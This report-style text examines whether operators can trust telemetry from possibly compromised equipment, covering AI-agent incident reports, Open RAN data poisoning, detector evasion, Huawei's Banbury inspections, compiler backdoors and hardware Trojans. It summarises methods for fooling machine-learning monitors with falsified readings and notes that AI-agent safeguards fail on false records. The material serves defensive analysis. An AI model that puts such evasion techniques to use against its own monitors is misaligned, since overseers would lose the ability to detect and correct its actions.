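Other safeguards for AI agents can also fail when telemetry is false. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes a system designed so that every statement in an AI-written incident report comes from a record the agent retrieved, and it reports no untraceable statements in ten trials. This is a good defence against a model that makes things up, but a report based on a false record will still be false, even if every statement has a source. Bilal and colleagues recommend checks that an agent cannot bypass, including policy rules and trial rollouts that are automatically reversed if something goes wrong. A policy rule can block a harmful repair whatever prompted it. A trial rollout offers weaker protection because the operator relies on telemetry to detect problems, and the compromised device may also control that telemetry.

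### False measurements from base stations

Research on mobile networks is closer to the threat from compromised equipment because it considers false measurements sent by the equipment itself. Open RAN is a way to build the radio part of a mobile network with components from different makers. Base stations send measurements, such as data speeds and the amount of radio capacity in use, to a controller. Applications on the controller, often made by other companies and based on machine learning, use these measurements to adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to a second.

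In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) considered what could happen if an attacker controlled a base station or altered its reports on the way to the controller. If the reports understate how much capacity a high-priority service is using, the controller may take capacity from it. They judged the potential harm greatest for applications that assign phones to cells or save energy, since false readings could lead a controller to switch off cells that people are using. They reasoned about these effects but did not measure them.

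Researchers measured how well a neural network could detect false reports. In an emulated network, 50 devices used three base stations for three hours, and the system recorded six measurements for each device every second. The researchers replaced some of these with random values drawn from a distribution whose mean and covariance were 1.2 to 1.5 times the true ones. The detection rate ranged from 62%, when the changes were small and the detector had only a short run of readings, to 99%, when the changes were larger and the run was longer.

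This result probably overstates the detector's ability. The detector had trained on examples of the same kind of forgery, which a real attacker would be unlikely to provide, and the false values were random rather than chosen to produce a particular effect. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid detection by making smaller changes, although these would probably do less harm.

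Another difficulty is that the detector needed 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most of the controller's decisions but too slow for those it must make within 10 milliseconds. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes a detector that checks reports and shares them through a database. Operators could exempt extremely time-sensitive applications, which would give an attacker good reason to target those applications.

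Other work suggests that the controllers' applications are easy to mislead. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) reports that feeding manipulated data to two applications, one that classifies interference and one that saves power, degraded network performance on a real testbed. The attackers did not need to know how the applications worked internally. False data could also come from phones as well as the base station. According to *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), an attacker could use a large group of compromised phones to falsify the measurements that phones contribute.

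### Industrial anomaly detectors

Factories and water plants use detectors that learn how a process normally behaves and flag departures from it. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two earlier attacks on them. Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors the detector monitored. Erba and colleagues trained a program on the normal relationships between sensors and used it to generate convincing readings. Their method needed no knowledge of the particular detector, worked against several kinds of neural network, and ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

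Erba and colleagues also tried replaying old readings, which worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored measurements. This fits the theory, since the remaining accurate readings don't match the recording. An attacker who computes false readings to match the accurate ones can succeed while controlling far fewer sensors.

Some attacks don't falsify any readings. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an AI attacker to disturb the timing of a liquid-mixing process, slowly wearing out the equipment and spoiling the product while staying within what the detectors classified as normal. They ran it against five types of neural-network detector on a testbed with commercial Siemens and Cisco equipment. The attack reduced recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29%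 to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. A company that supplies both the controllers and the monitoring software could have full knowledge. The experiments did not cover detectors that check readings against fixed physical rules, which may resist the attack better.

These detectors are often unreliable even when no attacker is trying to fool them. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found that two of them flagged about 80% of normal moments in SWaT data at their usual alarm threshold. The problem was the threshold, since the detectors' underlying scores separated attacks from normal operation fairly well. An operator with that many false alarms would have to raise the threshold or ignore the alarms, and either would help an attacker.

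Even a better-calibrated detector can miss attacks that change readings only slightly. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) presents a detector with an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT, where 1 would mean it caught every attack with no false alarms. On data from a second water system, WADI, the score fell to 0.615. Three of the 15 attacks in that dataset changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which limits how many attacks any detector of this kind can catch.

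### Wrong inputs in an operating network

Large network operators have records of what happens when telemetry is wrong by accident. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and two universities, examines the reports on all major outages in a large cloud provider's network between 2019 and 2024. A central controller in that network chooses routes based on how much traffic must travel between each pair of points and which links are available. Wrong inputs to this controller caused more than a third of the major outages and were the most common root cause.

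Because of a bug, one router operating system sent certain telemetry messages twice, and one of the two copies, at random, reported that the router's ports had received no packets. The control software treated the ports as faulty and removed working links from its map, which caused congestion. Many of the errors, however, arose after the data had left the routers. In one outage, an update to the software that assembles the map did not wait for every router to reply, so the map omitted about a third of the network's capacity. The controller then optimized routes for this incomplete map. The operator's existing checks looked for impossible inputs, such as an empty map, so they did not catch the error.

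Krentsel and colleagues built CrossCheck, a system that compares the controller's inputs with raw readings from the routers. It relies on two approximate rules. The bytes that leave one end of a link should arrive at the other, and the traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it. In practice, the counters at the two ends differed by less than 4% for 95% of links, and the incoming and outgoing totals agreed within 0.21% for 95% of routers.

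Suppose three links bring 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic into a router, and two of its outgoing links carry 50 and 70. The one remaining link must carry

(100 + 40 + 60) − (50 + 70) = 80

If the counters at both ends of that link wrongly report zero, CrossCheck has five estimates of the load: the two counters (0 and 0), the totals at the routers on either end (80 and 80), and the load expected from the demand that servers reported (80). It accepts 80 by majority vote. Krentsel and colleagues proved that this repair always works if the false counters are all on one link and the other inputs are correct.

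CrossCheck then compares the repaired load figures with the demand reported by the servers. A mismatch on a few neighbouring links suggests a faulty router, whereas mismatches across much of the network suggest that the demand figures are wrong. In the network where the team tested it, CrossCheck accepted the demand figures if they matched the repaired load to within about 5.6% on more than 71.4% of links.

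The team ran CrossCheck beside the live network for four weeks, without letting it control anything. It raised no false alarms and caught the only wrong input known to have occurred, a software bug that doubled every demand figure for most of three days. The existing checks had missed the bug. A single incident is too little to establish a detection rate, so the team also ran simulations:

| Simulated error | Result |
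|---|---|
| 2–3% of total demand missing | Detected 74% of the time |
| 5% or more of total demand missing | Detected every time |
| Up to 30% of counters set to zero | No false alarms |
| All counters wrong on a share of routers | No false alarms up to about 25% |
| Routers failing to report their forwarding rules | No false alarms up to about 4% of routers |

Accuracy improves with the size of the network. If a healthy link passes the comparison with probability p, and the system requires a share Γ of the n links to pass, then the chance of a false alarm is at most

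e^(−nD), where D = Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.8 and Γ = 0.7, D is about 0.028. The limit is about 6% for 100 links and less than one in a trillion for 1,000.

This calculation assumes that errors on different links are independent, which is reasonable for many bugs but not for an attack through a shared manufacturer. The study modelled only random errors. It also found that no major outage in five years involved simultaneous bugs in two of the three kinds of router signal that CrossCheck uses, but an attacker who controlled the router firmware could falsify all three at once.

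If every router in the network came from a compromised maker, their counters could report false but consistent readings. The servers' demand figures would still contradict those readings, so CrossCheck should raise an alarm. But it would identify the demand figures as the error, because it treats widespread mismatches as a sign of wrong demand. An engineer who investigated could find the real cause, but software that automatically discarded the suspect input would discard the accurate demand figures. The comparison is still worth making, and the core of CrossCheck is only about 350 lines of code and runs in roughly ten seconds. The comparison's value against an attacker depends on keeping the servers that measure demand outside the router maker's control.

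### Signed telemetry and attestation

Besides comparing readings for consistency, a monitor can use cryptography to establish where they came from. With signed telemetry, each device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short code, called a signature, for every record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record, and the check fails if even one digit has changed.

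Unlike encryption in transit, a signature stays with a record after it reaches the collector, so it would reveal an attacker's changes to the stored log. A signature alone does not reveal that a record was deleted or that an old one was sent again. To make both detectable, each record can include a time, a sequence number and a code that the device computes from the previous record.

Protection of this kind adds data and delay, which matter in fast control systems. According to *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a common method of protecting the link between a base station and its controller adds 57 bytes to each packet and a delay for encryption. The extra bytes equal about 4% of a 1,500-byte packet but more than half of a 100-byte report.

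Like the router certificates described earlier, a signature proves which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is true. The signature is still valid when altered firmware reports a false total, or when a sensor accurately reports a manipulated input.

Attestation addresses part of this weakness by checking the software that produces the readings. It usually relies on a small security chip, or a protected part of a larger one, that has its own secret key. When the device starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each program before running it. The chip combines these fingerprints one after another in a protected memory slot:

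new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they started. If an intruder has replaced the program that counts traffic, the value changes, and the replacement cannot change it back because the chip allows software only to add to the slot. To check the device, the operator sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the value in the slot, and the operator compares the value with the one expected for approved software. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

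Checking the fingerprint of a device's software is useful against someone who installs different firmware while the device is in transit, or an intruder who permanently alters its software later. It is weaker against an intruder who changes a program in memory after the device computes the fingerprint. Some systems reduce that risk by computing the fingerprint again during operation.

Attestation gives little protection against a dishonest maker. The maker normally supplies the approved software and the list of expected values, so a device whose official firmware miscounts traffic still passes every check. A maker that also controls the attestation chip's design or secret keys could produce a valid attestation for software the device is not running. To rely on attestation for equipment from such a maker, an operator needs someone independent to examine the approved software and the chip.

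## Inspections: can equipment from a distrusted maker be verified?

Britain has probably made the most thorough public attempt to inspect a distrusted maker's equipment. From 2010, engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, read Huawei's source code and tested its products for the British government and the telephone companies that used them. They found hundreds of flaws, but the government's technical experts did not think the Chinese state had caused them. For years, however, the engineers could not show that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks.

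### A laboratory that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) grew out of a contract that BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers about the contract until 2006, according to *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Government intelligence analysts later warned that an attack through Huawei's equipment would be very hard to detect or prevent. As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government suggested that the company set up a laboratory where British staff could examine its products. The centre opened in November 2010.

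Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed all its staff. In January 2013 there were 22 of them, all British and all required to pass an enhanced security check. The director, a former deputy director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, controlled the budget and hiring. GCHQ saw advantages in this arrangement because employees had direct access to Huawei's database of known defects, which outsiders seldom saw, and could press Huawei's engineers to improve. The committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain against deliberate flaws. It thought the benefits did not outweigh the risk of Huawei policing itself.

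In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, agreed with GCHQ that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and Darroch thought that staff who worked for anyone else would lose some of their access to code, equipment and engineers. Darroch did recommend stronger supervision, and in 2014 the government set up an Oversight Board. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, telecoms operators, Huawei and the centre. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found only minor problems, but the audits did not cover the quality of the technical work.

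Huawei did not begin to release the full set of code that the inspectors needed until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Huawei later had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware, and it sometimes missed these deadlines. In 2020 it was late on six of nine hardware requests, although the board did not think this had reduced the centre's effectiveness.

Inspectors tested products in two ways. In a product evaluation, they examined one device by itself, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they copied part of a real operator's network, using the operator's own settings where possible, and looked for weaknesses as an attacker would. Solution evaluations took much longer, so the centre aimed for only four a year.

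### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early verdicts were favourable. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covered 2014–15, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The *Annual Report 2016* and the 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, repeated this conclusion. However, the 2016 report said that Huawei's code was still below good industry practice, and that inspectors had found some of the flaws with widely available scanning software.

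The board's *Annual Report 2018* changed the verdict, saying the board could now give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks. One reason was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of its source code. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, and all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. Huawei's own engineers also could not reliably build the same product twice from the same code. Some products relied on outside software that would lose regular support in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the products for longer.

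| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source code | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 0 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | "No overall improvement" in product quality |

The centre grew from 30 staff in the 2016 report to 39 at the end of 2019 and became better at its job, so the lower verdict partly reflects better inspection. In the board's *Annual Report 2020*, which covers 2019, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on civilian security, attributed a rise in reported flaws to the inspectors' growing skill and some especially badly written components, and did not think the products had become worse. The board also stressed that "limited assurance" was a judgement about managing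 the risk over the long term and did not mean that British networks had become more vulnerable.

The board's *Annual Report 2021* was more mixed. The pandemic kept staff out of their secure building and reduced the number of evaluations. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but the centre kept finding the same sorts of problem in new work, and the board saw no overall improvement in quality. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. This matters because a maker that can influence the choice could steer inspectors away from the most important products. The government has since replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

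### Binary equivalence

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a device actually runs. Inspectors who approve the source code have learned something about a router only if that source code produced the binary inside it. Binary equivalence is proof of this link, and the procedure for establishing it is simple in outline:

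1. The maker gives the inspectors all the source code for a release, together with the compiler, the other tools and the settings that it used.
2. The inspectors set up a clean computer with those tools and build the binary themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one that the maker distributes.
4. They account for every difference between the two.
5. They confirm that the operator's equipment runs the same release.

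Two builds of the same code can differ even if no one has tampered with them. Many compilers, for example, write the date and time into the binary. The board therefore asked for binaries that were equivalent but not necessarily identical. Inspectors can ignore a twelve-byte difference in a timestamp, but a difference of the same size in the instructions that count packets might be an attack. A chaotic build process can produce thousands of harmless differences, which make a harmful one hard to find.

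The board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the fullest account of Huawei's chaotic build process. The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some produced different output from the same input or depending on the computer's settings. Different teams tracked their code in different ways. Some components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

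The centre first tried to match a binary to its source in 2011 and failed, because it had only the code that headquarters had chosen to send. In 2016 the board still thought the work showed promise. By 2018 Huawei and the centre had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have. The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, and in 2020 Huawei again supplied eight that met the requirement. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved each match through a special project for Britain rather than through its ordinary build process.

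In *Huawei*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, a critic argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant because the code it examined might not be the code in use. This overstates the problem for finding ordinary flaws. The centre also tested working equipment and analysed binaries directly, and a careless mistake in the source code is likely to appear in the product too. The criticism is much more convincing if the aim is to rule out a backdoor, because a maker that wanted to hide one from inspectors would leave it out of the source code it gave them.

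Even a perfect match proves only that the inspectors have the right code. The Oversight Board pointed out in 2019 that a match does not show that the code is secure or well made.

### Serious defects, with no sign of the Chinese state

The defects were obvious. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for a Huawei 4G base station, the later of which should have contained the company's improvements. It looked at OpenSSL, a free and widely used package for encrypting communications. Makers need to keep OpenSSL up to date because it handles data from untrusted sources. The earlier version of the base station's software contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. Huawei had cut this to six full copies and 17 partial ones in the later version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities,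 some dating from 2006.

The centre also counted calls to functions that copy blocks of memory. An unsafe copying function does not check whether the data will fit in the available space, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite other parts of the program and take control. Huawei's own rules had banned such functions. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, the software called safe copying functions over 5,000 times and unsafe ones over 600 times, or about 11% of the total. Inspectors also found lines that redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one, which would lead anyone reading the rest of the code to assume the check was taking place. The oversight board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

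In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, in code that directly handled customers' connections. Operators had to take extraordinary action to reduce the risk. Huawei's fix removed the flaws but added a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection.

Many Huawei products used an old operating system in which all programs shared one area of memory, so a vulnerability in any program could let an attacker take over everything running on the system. If the software that counts packets was running there too, an attacker who broke in through a different program could change the counts in the router's telemetry. The Oversight Board reported in 2020 that attackers who could reach the vulnerabilities in Huawei's equipment might access customers' traffic, reconfigure the equipment or stop it working. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited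 them in Britain.

The NCSC stated in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". They were basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit. Huawei quoted the NCSC's statement in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). Darroch had similarly written in 2013, when the centre had been running for only three years, that genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain the vulnerabilities found by then.

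This result does not settle whether Huawei's equipment contains a backdoor. Bad workmanship is not evidence of one, and the NCSC's statement covers only the defects that inspectors found, so it does not rule out a backdoor that they missed. A clever backdoor might also look exactly like an ordinary mistake. A missing length check gives an attacker the same access whether the programmer forgot it or left it out deliberately, and inspectors may not be able to tell which happened from the code alone.

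How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a product contains a backdoor, and that inspectors would find it 30% of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.072

or about 7%. If inspectors would have found it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The centre could count the flaws it found but not the ones it missed, so nobody can say which of these cases is closer to the truth. A government could get a rough idea by secretly planting backdoors in copies of the code and seeing how many its inspectors found. Bad code probably lowers the figure, since a backdoor is easier to hide among thousands of suspicious-looking lines than in a clean program.

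The reports are also weak evidence about how Huawei compares with its competitors. They compare Huawei with good industry practice, not with other makers that had faced the same scrutiny. GCHQ told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that people frequently discover flaws in every maker's equipment, and cited the American company Cisco as an example. Huawei's products may well have been worse than most, but a few dozen specialists reading one company's code for a decade will find flaws that nobody has looked for in other companies' code.

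### How sanctions made inspection harder

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which at the time included the evaluation centre. Some of the inspectors' tools and equipment arrived late or not at all. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, because this was the only way to keep the centre running.

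The sanctions also led Huawei to begin replacing American components in its products, and late in 2019 the centre started to examine the redesigned equipment. Its years of experience with the old designs were now less useful. It expected to need more time and more hardware expertise to reach the same level of confidence as before, which would limit the number of products it could examine.

Another problem was the old operating system, whose regular support was due to end in 2020. The sanctions probably made it harder for Huawei to get further help from the supplier. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to fix.

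The United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei again in May 2020. The sanctions made the Huawei equipment already in British networks harder to maintain and new equipment harder to inspect. The NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to give enough assurance about some Huawei products and advised operators to stop buying them. The UK government then announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its later direction also barred them from installing sanctions-affected Huawei equipment in full-fibre networks, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

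### Thompson's compiler

Even a tidy build process would not have ruled out a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to hide one.

The attacker starts by changing a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The password program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the change. The attacker can hide it because a compiler is itself a program, which an earlier copy of the compiler has to translate. The attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After building this compiler once, the attacker deletes both changes from its source code. From then on, the clean source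 code still produces a compromised compiler, because the compromised copy translates it.

This defeats binary equivalence if the maker supplies the compiler. Suppose the compiler adds a few instructions to any program that counts packets, so that the count omits traffic to one address. Both the maker's binary and the one that inspectors build with the maker's tools contain those instructions, so the two match, and the source code shows no sign of them. There is no public evidence that Huawei did this, but the board's tests could not have ruled it out.

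David Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a good defence for the compiler itself. The inspector needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler. The inspector translates the source code with the unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this final binary should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. If it has a hidden self-copying change, the two binaries will differ, because the unrelated compiler never inserted that change. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

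Wheeler's method works only if the unrelated compiler does not contain the same trick and the compiler being checked always produces the same output from the same input. Some of Huawei's tools failed the second condition. The method also does not detect a backdoor written openly in the source code or one in the chips. Thompson warned in his lecture that similar tricks at lower levels of a computer would be even harder to detect.

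### Lysne's question

In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (2018), the computer scientist Olav Lysne, who had led a Norwegian government committee on digital vulnerability, asked whether a customer can verify equipment when the maker may be the attacker. Most security research assumes that the maker is on the customer's side against outside attackers. Lysne surveyed the methods that might help, from reverse engineering to mathematical proof, and concluded that none of them could verify equipment as complex as modern telecoms products.

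Verification is difficult partly because no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever do harm. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then does nothing if the verdict is "harmful" and deletes every file if the verdict is "harmless". The detector would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave.

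This argument only rules out a single method that works for every possible program. An inspector needs to check just one particular router, and can refuse any product that is too complicated to analyse. Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating system kernel with roughly 9,000 lines of code, meets its specification. The practical obstacle is size. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that telecoms equipment contained over a million lines of code, and that nobody could go through so much and be sure of having found everything. A proof also needs a maker who writes the software with proof in mind, and Huawei was struggling to get the same program each time it built its software.

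Testing a device without reading its code can miss a backdoor that waits for a signal. For example, a router could work normally until it receives a packet containing a particular 64-bit number, and then stop recording traffic to one address. An attacker who knows the number needs to send only one packet. An inspector who doesn't know it would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities, even at a billion per second.

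Lysne saw more promise in long-term research on proof and in containing equipment that the customer cannot verify, so that a hostile device can do only limited harm. This fits the British experience fairly well, since Banbury's inspectors were good at finding particular flaws but the government never relied on inspection alone.

### Looking for changes in the chips

A chip can also contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to its circuits. A Trojan in a router's chip could falsify a count before any software reads it, so even perfect source code would not prevent this. Inspectors can look for Trojans by comparing the finished chip with its design.

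Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used chips from four generations of manufacturing, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean smaller and more densely packed circuits). Putting Trojans into finished chips would have been very difficult, so one member of the team altered the design files instead, which created small mismatches between the designs and the chips. Other members then opened the chips, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope, and used software to look for the mismatches by comparing the images with the altered design files. The software checked the standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a digital chip.

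They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the cells are so small that a speck of dust can cover several of them. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, a rate of about 0.03%. That is more than 13 false alarms for every real change it found, and somebody has to look at each one. The researchers thought better microscopes and a cleaner room would improve the results.

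This result is encouraging for anyone worried about tampering at the factory, but less so for modern equipment, because 28-nanometre manufacturing was already more than a decade old when the paper came out. The most advanced chips now have far smaller features and many more cells.

The method also works only if the design file is trustworthy. A company that designs its own chip and sends the file to an outside factory can use the comparison to find out whether the factory changed anything. The comparison doesn't help a customer who distrusts the designer, because a designer who wanted a Trojan would include it in the file, and the chip would match. As with Thompson's compiler, the opponent controls both of the things being compared. The customer would have to work out what all the circuits do and whether each has a legitimate purpose, which is far harder than spotting a difference.

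Other studies have examined Trojans that leave a chip's visible layout almost unchanged. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) designed one that altered only the chemical treatment of existing transistors and left the wiring unchanged. They applied it on paper to an Intel random number generator and showed that it could make secret keys far easier to guess while the output still passed standard tests. They expected it to escape inspection under a microscope. But Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could reveal such changes if the inspector first stripped the chip down to the right layer.

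Attackers also need very little space on a chip. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues built a working chip containing a Trojan about the size of a single logic gate. The Trojan slowly stored electrical charge whenever the processor performed an unusual sequence of operations, and gave the attacker control once the charge was high enough. Ordinary testing would almost never trigger it. An exhaustive comparison with the design might find the extra gate, but only on the chips that inspectors take apart.

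### Samples, installed units and updates

Chip inspection of this kind destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. If a maker has put the same Trojan into every unit, one unit is enough, provided that the inspectors can recognise the Trojan when they see it. Sampling is much weaker against someone who alters a few selected devices in transit. If a fraction p of the devices has a Trojan and inspectors examine n devices at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

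(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of devices are altered and inspectors examine 50, there is about a 60% chance that they miss every altered device, even if they never overlook a Trojan in a device they examine. They would have to examine, and so destroy, 299 devices for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker alters only one device in a thousand, a sample of 50 misses them all about 95% of the time. An attacker interested in one government office would alter even fewer.

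Inspectors also have to pick the sample at random rather than let the manufacturer choose it. The Banbury centre generally requested its hardware from Huawei, which could in principle have sent units that differed from the ones it sold. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking equipment from an operator's warehouse or, better, from a working network.

Inspectors can also use a few chips to check the rest of a batch. In *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed measuring how much power each chip uses as it works, taking a few apart to confirm that they are clean, and then looking for other chips whose measurements differ. In simulations, the method detected Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the circuit around them. It cannot help if every chip in the batch has the same Trojan, because it needs a few chips confirmed to be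 clean for comparison.

Software is easier to inspect at scale because copies are identical. Once inspectors have matched a binary to its source code, an operator can check each file's hash against the approved version before installing it, so one inspection can cover thousands of routers. After installation, the operator still has to find out what each router is actually running, usually by relying on attestation or the router's own report.

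But software also changes, and an inspection covers only the version examined. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software between them. Huawei described these as one product line, but the patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each version separately. It also could not rely on work done in other countries, because it had no evidence that anyone else was using the same code.

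In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee understood that the centre would test all updates for high-risk equipment before operators installed them. The later target was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. If a maker issues an update every three months, that schedule covers one release in eight. Inspecting every update would delay installation, and because many updates repair known vulnerabilities, operators who waited would leave those vulnerabilities open. Some operators did not wait for the inspectors. The board reported in 2018 that one had installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, and had not yet moved to a version that the centre could evaluate.

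### Why inspect at all

The most obvious reason for a government to pay for inspection, even if it can't rule out a backdoor, is that it also finds ordinary flaws, which are dangerous too. An intruder who exploits a missing length check can falsify telemetry just as well as a dishonest maker can. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. It normally told Huawei, the operators and the NCSC at the same time. But in 2019, when one flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Britain could delay giving Huawei the full details while operators protected themselves. It could not have done so if it had relied on Huawei to find the flaw.

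Inspection also makes deliberate sabotage harder and riskier. A maker can put a backdoor almost anywhere if its customers never look, but once it hands over its source code, it has to disguise the backdoor as a mistake, hide it in the compiler or the chips, or ship a different version from the one inspected. Binary equivalence makes the last option much harder, which is a good reason to insist on it even though it doesn't prove that the code is secure. A maker that was caught would also lose customers. Huawei told the US House Intelligence Committee that improper behaviour would ultimately be fatal to its business. Huawei is not a neutral source, but the incentive is real, and inspection strengthens it. The incentive would be weaker if a government ordered the company to cooperate, or if the backdoor could pass as a coding error.

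Third, inspectors can tell operators where to put their defences. GCHQ never regarded the centre as sufficient and told Parliament that it also relied on network design, contracts and its own technical work. It wanted operators to limit where they used Huawei equipment, make that equipment hard for attackers to reach, and monitor what it did. The centre's findings showed which products most needed these precautions. The board said it could offer even limited assurance only because Britain understood the defects in its existing equipment fairly well, largely thanks to the centre.

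Containment stops some attacks better than others. A firewall can keep outsiders from reaching a router's vulnerable software and can block a connection the router has no reason to make. Neither measure can detect a false traffic total; that still requires an independent measurement of the same traffic.

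## Incidents in which equipment deceived its operators

The British inspectors found flaws that could let an intruder alter what equipment reports, although the NCSC knew of nobody who had exploited them in Britain. Elsewhere, intruders have taken over equipment and hidden from its operators. In the best-documented cases, the equipment came mainly from Ericsson, Siemens and Cisco, which Western governments generally trust. There is no public proof that any of the three companies took part.

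| Case | Equipment | How the intruders got in | What they did | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens wiretaps | Ericsson telephone exchanges | Unknown, possibly with inside help | Copied calls and hid the tapping | About seven months, 2004–05 | Undelivered text messages |
| Stuxnet, Iran | Siemens industrial controllers | Malware on engineers' computers | Replaced live readings with recorded ones | At least two and a half years, to 2010 | A computer that kept restarting |
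| Salt Typhoon | Routers, mostly Cisco | Known flaws, weak passwords, trusted links | Copied traffic and wiretap data, and interfered with logs | Since 2019 or 2021, and still active in 2026 | At T-Mobile, odd commands on routers |
| Cameras in and near Ukraine | Internet cameras, makers not named | Default and guessed passwords | Watched the pictures | Since 2022 | Not disclosed |

### Hidden wiretaps in Athens

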